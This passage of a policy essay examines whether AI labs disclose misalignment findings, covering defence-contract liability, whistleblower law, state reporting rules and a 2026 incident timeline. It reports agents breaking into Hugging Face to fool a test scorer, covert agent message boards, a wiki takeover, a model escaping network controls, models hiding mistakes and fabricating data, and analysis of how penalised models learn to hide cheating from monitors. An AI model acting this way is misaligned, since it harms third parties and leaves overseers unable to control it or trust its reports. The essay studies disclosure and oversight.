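Even a custom model would be hard to fit under the rule, because a part is defective only if it fails to meet the contract's requirements. A contract can specify how strong a bolt must be, but it may not specify how often a model can invent a fact. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) complain that AI developers have borrowed terms such as "safety case" from engineering without the agreed limits on risk that go with them. They contrast this with military safety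 standards, which define acceptable risk, and with nuclear power, where an early risk analyst proposed a maximum of about 100 deaths a year per million people. Their suspicion that labs use talk of an arms race to lower standards is harder to prove, but they are right that a test can't show that a model failed a requirement unless someone has written one.

### Boyle and the value of a private warning

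Liability law gives military contractors another reason to confide in the government. In 1983 a Marine helicopter crashed into the sea off Virginia during a training exercise. David Boyle, the co-pilot, survived the impact but drowned. His father sued the manufacturer, part of United Technologies, arguing among other things that the escape hatch was badly designed because it opened outwards, against the pressure of the water. The families of service members generally can't sue the government over deaths in service, so the manufacturer is often the only possible defendant.

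In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court decided by five votes to four that a military contractor can escape liability for a design defect if it meets three conditions:

1. The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The supplier warned the government about dangers that the supplier knew about and the government didn't.

Justice Antonin Scalia explained that the third condition was needed because, without it, a manufacturer would have a reason to hide risks: a warning could disrupt the contract, while staying silent would carry no liability.

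The condition encourages labs to disclose dangers, but only to the government. In a hypothetical case, a lab knows that a military model sometimes ignores an order to stop, and it expects to pay $30 million in damages if it has no defence. Warning the government privately would delay the contract, costing the lab $10 million. If the first two conditions hold, that warning would save the lab $20 million overall. Telling the public too might cost another $5 million in lost customers without giving the lab any extra protection.

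Under ordinary product liability, a manufacturer that fails to warn the people who use its product may have to compensate them. *Boyle* weakens this incentive to warn users and leaves the buyer to decide whether to warn them. This makes sense if the buyer acts on what it learns, and the military has good reasons to. But the pilot, the public and other manufacturers may never hear about the danger. The defence also requires the supplier to warn only of dangers it knew about, so it does little to encourage a lab to look for misalignment.

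*Boyle* would probably protect AI companies less often than it protects aircraft manufacturers. Scalia gave the example of an official who orders standard helicopters by model number. The government hasn't chosen the design of the hatch, so the manufacturer would have no defence. The same reasoning would probably apply when an agency buys a commercial chatbot, because the agency hasn't chosen the chatbot's flaws.

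For a custom model, the lab would have to show that officials approved precise specifications and that the model met them. Nobody can specify everything a large neural network will do, and a model that deceives its operators has probably violated its specification. The defence fits better when the harm comes from something the agency requested. If the Air Force asked for a model that would keep a drone on its mission after it lost contact with its operators, and the lab warned that the drone might then ignore a recall order, the lab would have a reasonable case. *Boyle* shows how the law treats defence contractors in general, but it is weaker evidence of what a lab can expect in court for most misalignment.

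### Models built for the military

All of this assumes that a lab has signed a standard contract, but the leading labs' best-known military deals are "other transaction" agreements, which are generally exempt from the standard purchasing rules. In June and July 2025, the Pentagon hired OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI to develop prototypes under these agreements, each worth up to $200 million. *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (Pistillo and Stix, 2025) describes such agreements as a blank page on which the two sides can negotiate almost anything.

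The four clauses above may therefore not bind these labs unless the parties wrote them into their agreements. An agreement could impose stricter secrecy than the standard approval clause, or it could guarantee the lab's right to publish. Outsiders can't tell which from the regulations.

Some of the work involves models that the public can't use. According to Pistillo and Stix, the companies will build custom versions for classified settings, partly by fine-tuning models (training them further) on the Pentagon's own data. Anthropic had already announced Claude Gov, a family of models for national security agencies, in June 2025. It said the models had gone through the same safety testing as its other models and refused less often when working with classified material. Anthropic published no test results or system card with the announcement. OpenAI offered custom national security models on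 a limited basis that month, also without a public system card.

A system card for the commercial version is a poor substitute. Fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour in ways its developers don't expect. In a 2025 experiment by Jan Betley and colleagues, training a model to write insecure code also made it give harmful and deceptive answers to questions unrelated to code. A model trained on non-public data to refuse less often could differ from the commercial version in the behaviour the system card describes, and its users might be the only people able to notice.

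In a memo for Apollo Research, Pistillo and Stix propose that the Pentagon itself test whether models lie, sabotage tasks, underperform on purpose, copy themselves elsewhere or secretly pass information to outsiders, among other behaviours. Officials would decide in advance which results were acceptable and award a full production contract only if the prototype met that standard. Real-world trials would begin with low stakes and unclassified data.

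This would make it much harder for labs to hide misalignment from the government, though its effect on what the public learns is less certain. A lab with a production contract at stake would have more reason to keep bad results from competitors and journalists, and the government might own the results anyway. But findings from the unclassified trials should be easier to release than findings from a classified network, and because the parties can negotiate any terms they like, the Pentagon could require the lab to publish a summary.

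### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

If officials used a lab's own safety reports against it, other labs would have a reason to publish fewer. The best available test of this is the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over permitted uses of its models, which led the government to label the company a supply chain risk in early 2026.

One law behind such labels, 10 U.S.C. 3252, concerns the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a national security system. Department of War rules require senior officials to find in writing that excluding a supplier is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and to notify Congress. But officials can limit what they reveal about their reasons, and when they do, neither a federal court nor the government's bid protest office can review the exclusion. In principle, a lab could lose military work because of a misalignment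 finding and never learn why.

Anthropic sued in March. Government lawyers argued that the company might disable or alter its models during military operations if it thought the Pentagon had crossed its limits. Later that month Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the measures. She found that the government had probably retaliated against Anthropic for publicizing the dispute, citing complaints in Pentagon records about the company's hostile manner in the press. In April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related designation under a different law while it considered the case.

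Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, came closest to attacking Anthropic's safety publications when he told CNBC in March that the company's policy preferences were built into Claude through its constitution and would pollute the military supply chain. The constitution is a public document describing how Anthropic wants its models to behave, so Michael was objecting to behaviour that Anthropic intended, not to misalignment. The government's main arguments in court didn't rely on a system card or on tests showing that Claude deceives people.

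The dispute is therefore strong evidence that public criticism of the Pentagon can be expensive, but weak evidence that publishing a misalignment finding would be. A cautious executive might still worry, because an official willing to cite a model's published values as a danger to soldiers could just as easily cite a published test in which the model ignored instructions. The commercial pressure continued after the July hacks. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that technology companies were then proposing ideas to keep federal contracts flowing.

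### What employees can report

An employee who thinks a lab is hiding a dangerous fault can go over its head, but the law protects only some reports to some people. Under 10 U.S.C. 4701, Pentagon contractors can't fire, demote or otherwise punish employees for disclosing what they reasonably believe is evidence of:

- gross mismanagement or gross waste of money in a Pentagon contract or grant
- an abuse of authority or a violation of law related to one
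- a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety

The employee can go to a member of Congress, an inspector general, the Government Accountability Office, a Pentagon official who oversees the contract, law enforcement, a court or grand jury, or someone at the company responsible for dealing with misconduct. The list excludes journalists, outside evaluators and rival labs. It also excludes the government's AI testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, because they belong to the Commerce Department and don't normally oversee Pentagon contracts.

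Whether a misalignment finding qualifies depends on what the model does. Evidence that a targeting model hides its mistakes from its operators would probably qualify as a danger to safety, but evidence that a model cheats on coding tests probably wouldn't qualify unless the lab broke the law or seriously mismanaged the contract by hiding it. The statute protects people working under contracts and grants. The labs' prototype agreements are "other transactions", which are legally neither, so the statute may not protect people working under them.

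An employee who suffers retaliation has three years to complain to the Pentagon's inspector general. The employee can sue if the department denies a remedy or does not decide within 210 days. That is a long wait in the AI industry, where labs replace their models in about the same time. The remedies include reinstatement with back pay.

The statute's largest exclusion is for contractors' employees who discover something while working for an intelligence agency, or whose report relates to that agency's activities. The exclusion covers the NSA even though it is part of the Pentagon, so a lab employee who learned of a deceptive model through an NSA contract would need other protection. A separate law, 50 U.S.C. 3234, forbids retaliation against intelligence contractors' employees who report to approved officials or to the intelligence committees in Congress. Unlike section 4701, it gives them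 no right to sue.

Neither law lets anyone give classified information to people who aren't allowed to have it. An employee with a clearance can take a classified finding to an inspector general who is cleared to receive it. For urgent problems in intelligence work, a 1998 law lets employees report to the congressional intelligence committees through the inspector general. An employee who gives the same finding to a newspaper risks prosecution, even if it shows that the government is relying on a deceptive model.

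41 U.S.C. 4712 offers similar protection for contractors to civilian agencies. The Commerce Department (2025) listed it among the laws in a memo on the purchasing rules its staff have followed since January 2026. The rule the government proposed in June also keeps the existing whistleblower protections, according to Greenberg Traurig.

Employees can also make money by exposing fraud. The False Claims Act lets a private person sue a contractor on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered, usually between 15 and 30 percent. Whistleblowers filed 979 such suits in fiscal year 2024, although many concerned health care rather than defence. The person who brought the MORSECORP case received $851,000. These suits begin under seal, so the government learns of the accusation first and the public may not learn of it for years. They also require a false claim for money, and a worrying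 test result is not by itself such a claim.

Most people at a frontier lab don't work on government contracts, and for them the main difficulty is that hiding misalignment is often legal. In an open letter in June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind argued that ordinary whistleblower protections were inadequate because they focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried the employees weren't yet regulated.

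California has closed part of this gap. Since January 2026, state law has protected employees who assess or manage critical safety risks at frontier developers. They can report a specific and substantial danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. But the danger must come from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A model that habitually lies to its users wouldn't meet that definition. Employees can also report violations of the law itself.

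The EU's whistleblower directive goes further in that it can protect people who go public if officials fail to act in time or if the danger is imminent. The AI Act extends the directive to breaches of the Act, but the directive doesn't cover classified information.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would create a federal equivalent. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with supporters from both parties. It would protect people who report that a company broke federal law while developing or using AI, or failed to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. It would also cover reports of security lapses that might let a foreign entity steal advanced AI. An employee could complain to the Labor Department and then go to court, and could win double back pay. Companies couldn't make staff sign these rights away.

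The bill had not passed either chamber by the end of 2025. It would help most with findings that are plainly dangerous but that no law requires the lab to disclose, such as a model's tendency to break into computers. It would protect reports to regulators, law enforcement, Congress or managers, so an employee who went straight to a journalist would still be taking a risk.

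## What labs disclosed and withheld in 2025 and 2026

Frontier labs published more about real misbehaviour by their models in the second half of 2026 than they had in 2025, even though the US government was tightening its control over those models. This counts against the simplest form of the argument, that labs disclose less when their models are treated as national assets. But OpenAI also left the public unaware of two episodes for about ten weeks each, and outsiders had to reveal one of them. The evidence so far suggests that OpenAI's reasons had more to do with commercial, legal and organisational concerns than with national security.

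In the table below, a lab "knew" about a finding once one of its teams had seen the behaviour, even if its executives hadn't heard about it.

| Finding | When the lab knew | When the public learned | Who revealed it | Harm to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models resort to blackmail in a simulated company | By June 2025 | June 2025 | Anthropic | None (staged) |
| Anthropic and OpenAI test each other's models | June to July 2025 | August 2025 | The labs | None (staged) |
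| Models deceive testers in OpenAI and Apollo's experiments | By September 2025 | September 2025 | OpenAI and Apollo | None (staged) |
| OpenAI's agents build an internal message board | Late May 2026 | 5 August 2026 | OpenAI | Little at first |
| OpenAI's agents overrun a German wiki | Probably by 21 June 2026 | 4 September 2026 | Outside researchers and Reuters | Thousands of unwanted posts |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | 20 July 2026 | 16 July (the attack), 21 July (OpenAI's part) | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Yes |
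| Anthropic's models enter three organisations' systems | 24 July 2026 | 30 July 2026 | Anthropic | Yes |
| Claude Mythos 5 acts without permission on the internet during a British test | By August 2026 | August 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | None reported |
| Six further cases at OpenAI | Various dates | 16 September 2026 | OpenAI | No serious harm reported |
| An OpenAI model escapes during training | 20 September 2026 | By 26 September 2026 | OpenAI | None reported |
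| GPT-6.1 Astra fails alignment tests | By September 2026 | 28 September 2026 | The Wall Street Journal and OpenAI | None (unreleased) |

Most of the 2025 findings came from staged tests, and labs were fairly open about them. Such tests harm nobody and give officials little reason to intervene. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own misalignment tests on each other's models. Anthropic published *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, which reported that OpenAI's o3 was better aligned than Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4 on most measures, though some other OpenAI models were more willing than comparable Claude models to help with misuse. In 2026, the labs had to decide how to handle incidents that happened outside staged tests.

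### What OpenAI knew before the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI's August 2026 technical report gives dates for several warnings that came after the agents' message board was first seen in an internal software store in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to agents taking a cybersecurity test. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. After another alert on 5 July, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of the store. The next day OpenAI told JFrog, which makes the store's software, about the flaw the agents had used. OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and agents broke into Hugging Face four days later.

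OpenAI could warn a supplier within a day because security teams have a routine for reporting software flaws, but it apparently had no routine for reporting that its own models had exploited a flaw and were leaving each other messages. OpenAI staff first described the message board publicly on 5 August at Black Hat, a security conference.

OpenAI went public within a day of linking its agents to the Hugging Face attack. It had little choice, because Hugging Face had already announced the attack and had found the name of an OpenAI server among the traces. OpenAI could still choose how much to say, and some people in the industry thought it had said very little. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that AI executives were demanding more details, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had dodged journalists' questions about it.

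On 28 July OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agents had also used four accounts on four other services. In its 37-page report of 26 August, OpenAI conceded that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that the report left out the instructions OpenAI had given the agents. The report also contained less technical evidence than Hugging Face's own account.

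The independent investigation filled some of the gaps. METR and Redwood Research found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The agents had already worked out how to produce the test's answers. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so they could fool it into accepting those answers. This is more worrying than looking up answers, and the public might not have learned of it from OpenAI alone.

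But OpenAI's terms kept the investigators from examining the May incidents or the agents' later takeover of part of OpenAI's infrastructure. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, thought these terms made a genuinely independent investigation impossible (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*).

METR says OpenAI limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30 and withheld some figures to protect intellectual property. A lab protecting a national asset might remove the same material, but a lab with no government involvement would also have good reason to hide it from competitors.

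### Anthropic and the British test

Anthropic disclosed its three incidents with less prompting. It published its account six days after identifying them and three days after contacting the affected organisations. The two it reached hadn't noticed anything, so Anthropic could probably have stayed silent for longer.

Anthropic's account included details it could easily have left vague. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious software package to a public site, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. Anthropic conceded that the lengths the model went to fell short of ideal behaviour. An unreleased research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and got into one company's application, then stopped when it identified the company as real. Anthropic also argued that its incidents were less serious than OpenAI's because its models hadn't needed to exploit an unknown flaw to get online.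 Competition sometimes encourages disclosure, since a lab that discloses after a rival can compare itself favourably with that rival.

A government can also publish bad news about a strategically important model. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had acted without authorisation on the live internet during the institute's tests.

This is evidence against the idea that findings are withheld from the public once a government has them. It's weaker evidence about the United States, because the institute belongs to a different government and had no stake in protecting the commercial or strategic position of an American model developer.

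### The wiki incident

On 4 September 2026 a research group called the Nightingale Collective published evidence that AI agents had overrun DSEwiki, a nearly abandoned German website for programmers. The agents made about 17,000 posts under more than 3,700 names, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). They shared test answers and ways around OpenAI's controls. When a moderator began deleting their pages in June, the agents made backups.

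The posts began on 24 May. Visitors using OpenAI's network in San Francisco first browsed the site on 21 June. SiliconANGLE reports that the editing stopped the next day, but Nolan says the episode lasted roughly two months. The researchers inferred that OpenAI's staff had found the agents and shut them down.

OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September but didn't say when it had learned of it. According to Nolan, unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured the employees, but that denial doesn't cover the alleged pressure from executives.

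OpenAI said it had historically treated misalignment "largely as a research question" and reported it in publications such as system cards. It saw the wiki as another example of behaviour it had already described. The Hugging Face attack was handled through the usual security incident response because it had compromised two companies' systems. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard* quotes the company as wanting standards for sharing incidents, "not just misalignment properties of our models". The difference between properties and incidents matters because a system card can warn that a model tends to communicate without permission but omit that it did so thousands of times on somebody else's website.

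This explanation is plausible for the first few weeks, when OpenAI quickly told JFrog about a software flaw but left the message board to its researchers. It fits OpenAI's later conduct less well. On 28 July the company said publicly that it had found no other activity as severe or as large in scale as the Hugging Face attack. That may have been true, but it wouldn't have led anyone to suspect the wiki incident. Two members of Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, also asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases, and Ryan said the company refused to answer. Treating misalignment as research wouldn't explain such a refusal.

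The European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent it a report about the wiki but wouldn't say when it arrived. If the report came before 4 September, a regulator knew about the incident while the public didn't, which would be a clear case of displacement. If it came later, OpenAI was reporting what journalists had already revealed.

### OpenAI's disclosure framework

OpenAI published the framework it had promised on 16 September. According to Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, it works like this:

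- Any employee can flag a suspected case of misalignment, and safety and alignment teams review it.
- If the case is ready for disclosure, OpenAI reports it publicly within six business days.
- If it needs a minor investigation, OpenAI reports it within 12 business days.
- Complex cases, usually those involving third parties, take longer.
- An employee who wants to disclose a case but is overruled can take it to senior leadership.

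The framework favours disclosure even when OpenAI isn't sure how much an incident matters, and OpenAI can issue a first notice before it finishes investigating. These are improvements, because if the company had followed such rules in May, other labs might have heard about the message board before agents used a rebuilt version of it to attack Hugging Face.

But OpenAI still decides which cases qualify and how long each one needs. The wiki incident involved a third party, so it might well have gone onto the slowest track. Security and legal obligations can also delay the details. Treating models as national assets could add to these delays, because a confidentiality promise to the government might count as such an obligation. An analyst quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI flags new concerning AI behavior, to track model misalignment regularly* (2026) called the process a step in the right direction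 but noted that it remains internal and voluntary.

OpenAI released six cases along with the framework. In one, an unreleased model wrote notes to itself that included directions to ignore its developer's messages. OpenAI found 27 affected notes. During the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, models tried to conceal mistakes and made up missing historical data. Other models uploaded files to public websites without asking. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* describes the cases as behaviour OpenAI had observed in the previous six months, but Fried and Sabin date the earliest to October 2025. OpenAI may have noticed that case long after it happened.

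The framework had its first test on 20 September. A research model in training was trying to identify the author of a blog post, and when the permitted search tool didn't help, the model found a gap in OpenAI's network controls and used it to question chatbots on the internet. OpenAI's monitoring caught this within about 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the training run continued for another two and a half hours, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026).

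OpenAI had made the escape public by 26 September, so it met its shortest deadline. It also admitted embarrassing details. According to 机器之心's *OpenAI又停训了* (2026), a Chinese-language account, OpenAI found that its systems had missed or underrated earlier attempts of the same kind, and that one monitoring tool didn't cover this training environment. The company paused tool-using training and testing of its most capable models, its second pause in less than three months. No victim was likely to expose the escape, although a long pause would have been hard to hide from OpenAI's staff.

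Two days later Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. Because OpenAI did not release the model, the public might otherwise have learned nothing about these failures.

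On 6 November, Kovacs (2026) described two more cases of model misbehaviour at OpenAI in *OpenAI Model Wrote Its Own Network Code to Get Around Sandbox Restrictions*. In one, a model tried to trick automated graders with fake notes.

### Contained incidents take longer to emerge

Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, argues that companies are under more pressure to disclose incidents that harm third parties than incidents that stay inside their own systems, which can remain hidden. CNAS's *Washington Can’t Afford to Ignore AI’s Warning Shot* (2026) cites this argument and adds that an OpenAI employee told TIME that related incidents had "been happening for a while" internally.

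The dates from 2026 mostly support Greenblatt. They also separate two kinds of delay, because a lab can't disclose what it hasn't noticed.

| Incident | Time until the lab noticed | Time from noticing to public disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal message board | About 2 weeks | About 10 weeks |
| German wiki | Up to 4 weeks | Up to 11 weeks |
| Hugging Face attack | 9 days | 1 day |
| Anthropic's three incidents | Up to about 3 months | 6 days |
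| OpenAI's September escape | About 15 minutes | At most 6 days |

The Hugging Face and Anthropic incidents involved break-ins at other organisations, and both labs disclosed them publicly within a week of understanding what had happened. The message board, which did little harm to outsiders at first, stayed secret for much longer. The wiki incident arguably had a victim, but a moderator of a nearly abandoned website was poorly placed to prove whose agents had overrun it. Many of the agents used names that mentioned OpenAI, but anyone can choose such a name.

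OpenAI did, however, disclose the September escape quickly, even though nobody outside the company had complained. On 20 July, the day it linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack, it also published *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which describes new kinds of failure during limited internal use of a model. OpenAI had paused access to the model, built new tests and added monitoring before letting staff use it again. OpenAI was therefore selective in staying silent about contained incidents, and it seems to have been most willing to disclose a problem once it could also describe a fix.

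Five incidents are too few to establish a pattern, and many of the dates depend on the labs' own accounts. The table also leaves out any incident that is still secret. If labs have kept many contained incidents to themselves, the true average delay is much longer than these cases suggest.

### Measuring transparency

Labs can publish more incidents than the year before while disclosing a smaller share of those that occurred. Suppose labs had 20 serious incidents one year and published 10, then had 60 the next year and published 15. The number published would rise by half, but the share would fall from 50 percent to 25 percent. Something like this could have happened in 2026, because models became more capable and labs ran far more agents, which may have led to more incidents.

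The average company's score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, the best-known measure of openness, fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Some of the drop may be due to new questions and the addition of less open companies, and the index also covers subjects other than misalignment, such as training data. The scores show that labs were not becoming steadily more open before the June 2026 executive order, but they predate the order and so can't show its effect.

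A useful measure of disclosure would need a count of all the misbehaviour labs find. According to CNAS, at least one in six successful completions by frontier models on METR's hardest tasks involved cheating, so labs must see far more misbehaviour than they could describe case by case. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in more depth. If labs published even the totals from such logs, outsiders could estimate what share of the serious cases became public.

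Even complete logs could be misleading. *Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) models what happens when a lab penalises a model in training each time a monitor catches it cheating. Suppose a successful cheat earns 1 point and a caught one earns nothing. The model then earns more by hiding its cheating if the drop in its chance of getting caught is greater than the points it loses by hiding. For example, if the monitor catches 90 percent of open cheating, the model earns 0.1 points on average by cheating openly. If the monitor catches only 40 percent of hidden cheating, and the model loses 0.1 points by hiding it, the model earns 0.5 points on average.

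Penalizing a model for detected cheating can teach it to hide the cheating, so the lab records fewer incidents while the model keeps cheating. Hochberg finds that on tasks that can't be solved honestly, a penalty alone prevents this only if the monitor catches nearly all hidden cheating. The finding comes from a mathematical model and doesn't show that any lab's training has had this effect, but OpenAI gives the same risk as its reason for not changing the rewards when its misalignment monitors flag something. Hochberg therefore recommends that labs report both incidents and fixes to an independent body. A lab that reports a fall in incidents should also explain how it knows they haven't become harder to detect.

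### Competing explanations

The timing only weakly supports the idea that treating models as national assets caused OpenAI's silence. A team saw the message board in late May, about a week before the executive order and more than two weeks before the export controls on Anthropic, so neither can explain why OpenAI first treated it as an internal matter. The wiki incident fits better, because OpenAI's staff apparently found the agents there on 21 June, nine days after the government had forced a rival's best models offline. An executive could easily have concluded that it was a bad time to announce that OpenAI's agents had taken over a website. But no public evidence shows that anyone at OpenAI reasoned this way, and the silence lasted for two months after the government lifted the controls.

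OpenAI's quick disclosure of its part in the Hugging Face attack is harder to reconcile with fear of officials. The attack combined disobedience with advanced hacking, so it was the sort of finding most likely to alarm a government, yet OpenAI disclosed its part much faster than it had disclosed the wiki. The threat of exposure evidently outweighed any such fear. The government isn't known to have responded to the July disclosures with anything like the June order against Anthropic, so labs may also have learned that admitting misalignment was safer than they had expected.

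Lawsuits are another plausible reason for silence. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* reports that 15 states told OpenAI to preserve evidence about the Hugging Face attack, and that California's attorney general was reportedly investigating it. OpenAI brought in outside lawyers, and the security firm CrowdStrike worked partly to assist them. A company in that position would normally be wary of volunteering a second, similar incident. This could explain OpenAI's silence about the wiki in August, but not its silence in June.

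The best direct evidence is for commercial motives, because METR recorded intellectual property as the reason for OpenAI's redactions. Selling shares could strengthen those motives. Anthropic filed to go public on 26 October 2026, according to Fortune, and a company about to sell shares doesn't want investors to read that its models break into other people's computers. But investors can sue a company that hides important risks from them, so a share sale can also force it to disclose bad news. Anthropic published its July account three months before the filing, and it's difficult to tell whether it did so despite the coming sale or partly because of it.

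Labs also had reasons to disclose more. By September the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were calling for slower AI development, and accounts of misbehaving models support that case. Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, told Axios that responsible disclosure was part of how the company could pace development. Disclosure might therefore have grown partly because what the labs wanted from governments had changed. If so, labs could disclose less once they got a slowdown or gave up on one.

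Labs probably disclose quickly when a victim could expose them, and scrutiny after July probably made OpenAI more willing to publish contained incidents too. The treatment of frontier models as national assets may have made OpenAI more cautious in June, but the other causes can explain nearly all of the record so far without it.

### Observations that would separate the causes

Each possible cause of delay would produce a different pattern. If labs mainly fear exposure, they should be slowest to publish incidents that no outsider could trace to them, regardless of what the model did. If they fear lawsuits, delays should lengthen after a legal threat for the incidents most like the one in dispute. If a share sale causes delays, they should occur only at the company selling shares, and mostly around the time of the sale.

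Treating models as national assets should have its largest effect on the models and behaviour that officials care about most. Researchers could compare one lab's delays in publishing findings about covered frontier models and its other models, before and after the government finished its framework in August 2026. Suppose the average delay rose from 20 to 50 days for covered models and from 20 to 25 days for the rest. A general fear of lawsuits or bad publicity would not easily explain the extra 25 days.

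A comparison of how labs disclose misalignment in covered and weaker models should match findings by type, because covered models are better at hacking and may produce more alarming incidents. A good test would use an ordinary kind of misbehavior, such as lying about completed work. If a lab reports this promptly for a weaker model but waits months for a covered one, the danger of publishing the details isn't a convincing reason for the delay. Outsiders can't make this comparison because the government doesn't publish a list of covered models.

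OpenAI could provide better evidence if each report under its framework gave the dates when the behaviour happened, when staff noticed it, when the company told any government, and when it told the public. It could also name the type of obligation behind any delay without revealing the sensitive details. If OpenAI rarely cited national security, the argument that treating models as national assets discourages disclosure would be much weaker in its case, unless the government had told the company to leave that reason out.

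When a contained incident leaks months later, journalists should ask whether any official already knew about it, because that distinguishes displacement, where an official knew, from suppression, where none did. The European Commission could settle much of this question in the wiki case by releasing the date it received OpenAI's report.

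## Reporting laws, and whether telling the government is enough

Frontier labs must report some safety incidents to officials, but the current rules leave out most misalignment findings and keep the reports from the public. A bill in Congress would cover much more misalignment but wouldn't make the reports public either. Telling the government is better than telling nobody, but it isn't enough, because these rules don't ensure that other labs and independent researchers learn what went wrong.

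| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Usual deadline | Who receives the report | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services | Anonymised yearly summary from January 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Anonymised yearly summary from January 2028 |
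| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | The state emergency agency and attorney general | Anonymised yearly summary by January 2029 |
| EU code of practice | In use since August 2025, with enforcement due from August 2026 | 2 to 15 days | The EU's AI Office and national authorities | No incident reports |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | A bill in a House committee | 7 days | Commerce Department | Nothing |

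### What counts as an incident in the three states

California's SB 53 applies to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 calculations, or a hundred trillion trillion. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the act, they must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

1. Someone steals, changes or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), and this leads to death or injury.
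2. A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a model causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk.

As in California's whistleblower law, a catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The model must contribute to this harm in a single incident by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading the control of its developer or user.

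The deception clause matters most for misalignment because it is the only one that can apply before anyone has suffered harm. But it is narrow, covering only a model that deceives its developer to get round controls. That excludes lying to customers, and usually excludes faking results on a coding test. The clause also excludes behaviour in a test designed to provoke it, such as Anthropic's blackmail experiment. The deception must also demonstrate a higher risk of catastrophe, and the lab is the first to judge whether it does.

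Late amendments limited the clauses on stolen weights and loss of control to incidents that cause death or injury, according to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*. If a model escapes its developer's control without hurting anyone, the escape now counts as a reportable incident only if it meets the deception clause. The same is true of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which injured nobody and isn't known to have caused close to $1 billion in damage.

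The computing threshold is another gap. Labs keep finding ways to train better models with less computing, so a leading model could be trained with fewer than 10^26 calculations and not be covered by the law, however deceptive it was. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the definition.

A lab must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Labs with revenue above $500 million must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months. These summaries could reveal problems with unreleased models that never get a system card.

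New York's RAISE Act was broader when the legislature passed it in June 2025. That version also covered a model that acted on its own without a user's request, if this was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill lacked "adequate specificity" and signed amendments in March 2026 that aligned it with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, covers the same four kinds of incident as California's law.

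New York's reporting deadline is stricter than California's. Labs have 72 hours instead of 15 days, and the period starts once a lab knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. California's period starts from "discovering the critical safety incident", so a lab that hasn't yet decided whether an incident is critical could argue that the 15 days haven't started.

Illinois became the third state to pass such a law when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The law uses the same definitions, sets a 72-hour deadline, and requires large labs to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor can see unredacted documents, and the lab must publish a redacted copy of the audit report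 within 30 days of receiving it.

The auditor checks whether the lab follows its published safety procedures, including the one for identifying incidents. The audit doesn't directly cover the duty to report incidents to the state, which is in a different section of the act. Still, an auditor who reads the lab's records could notice an incident the lab never reported.

### What the public sees

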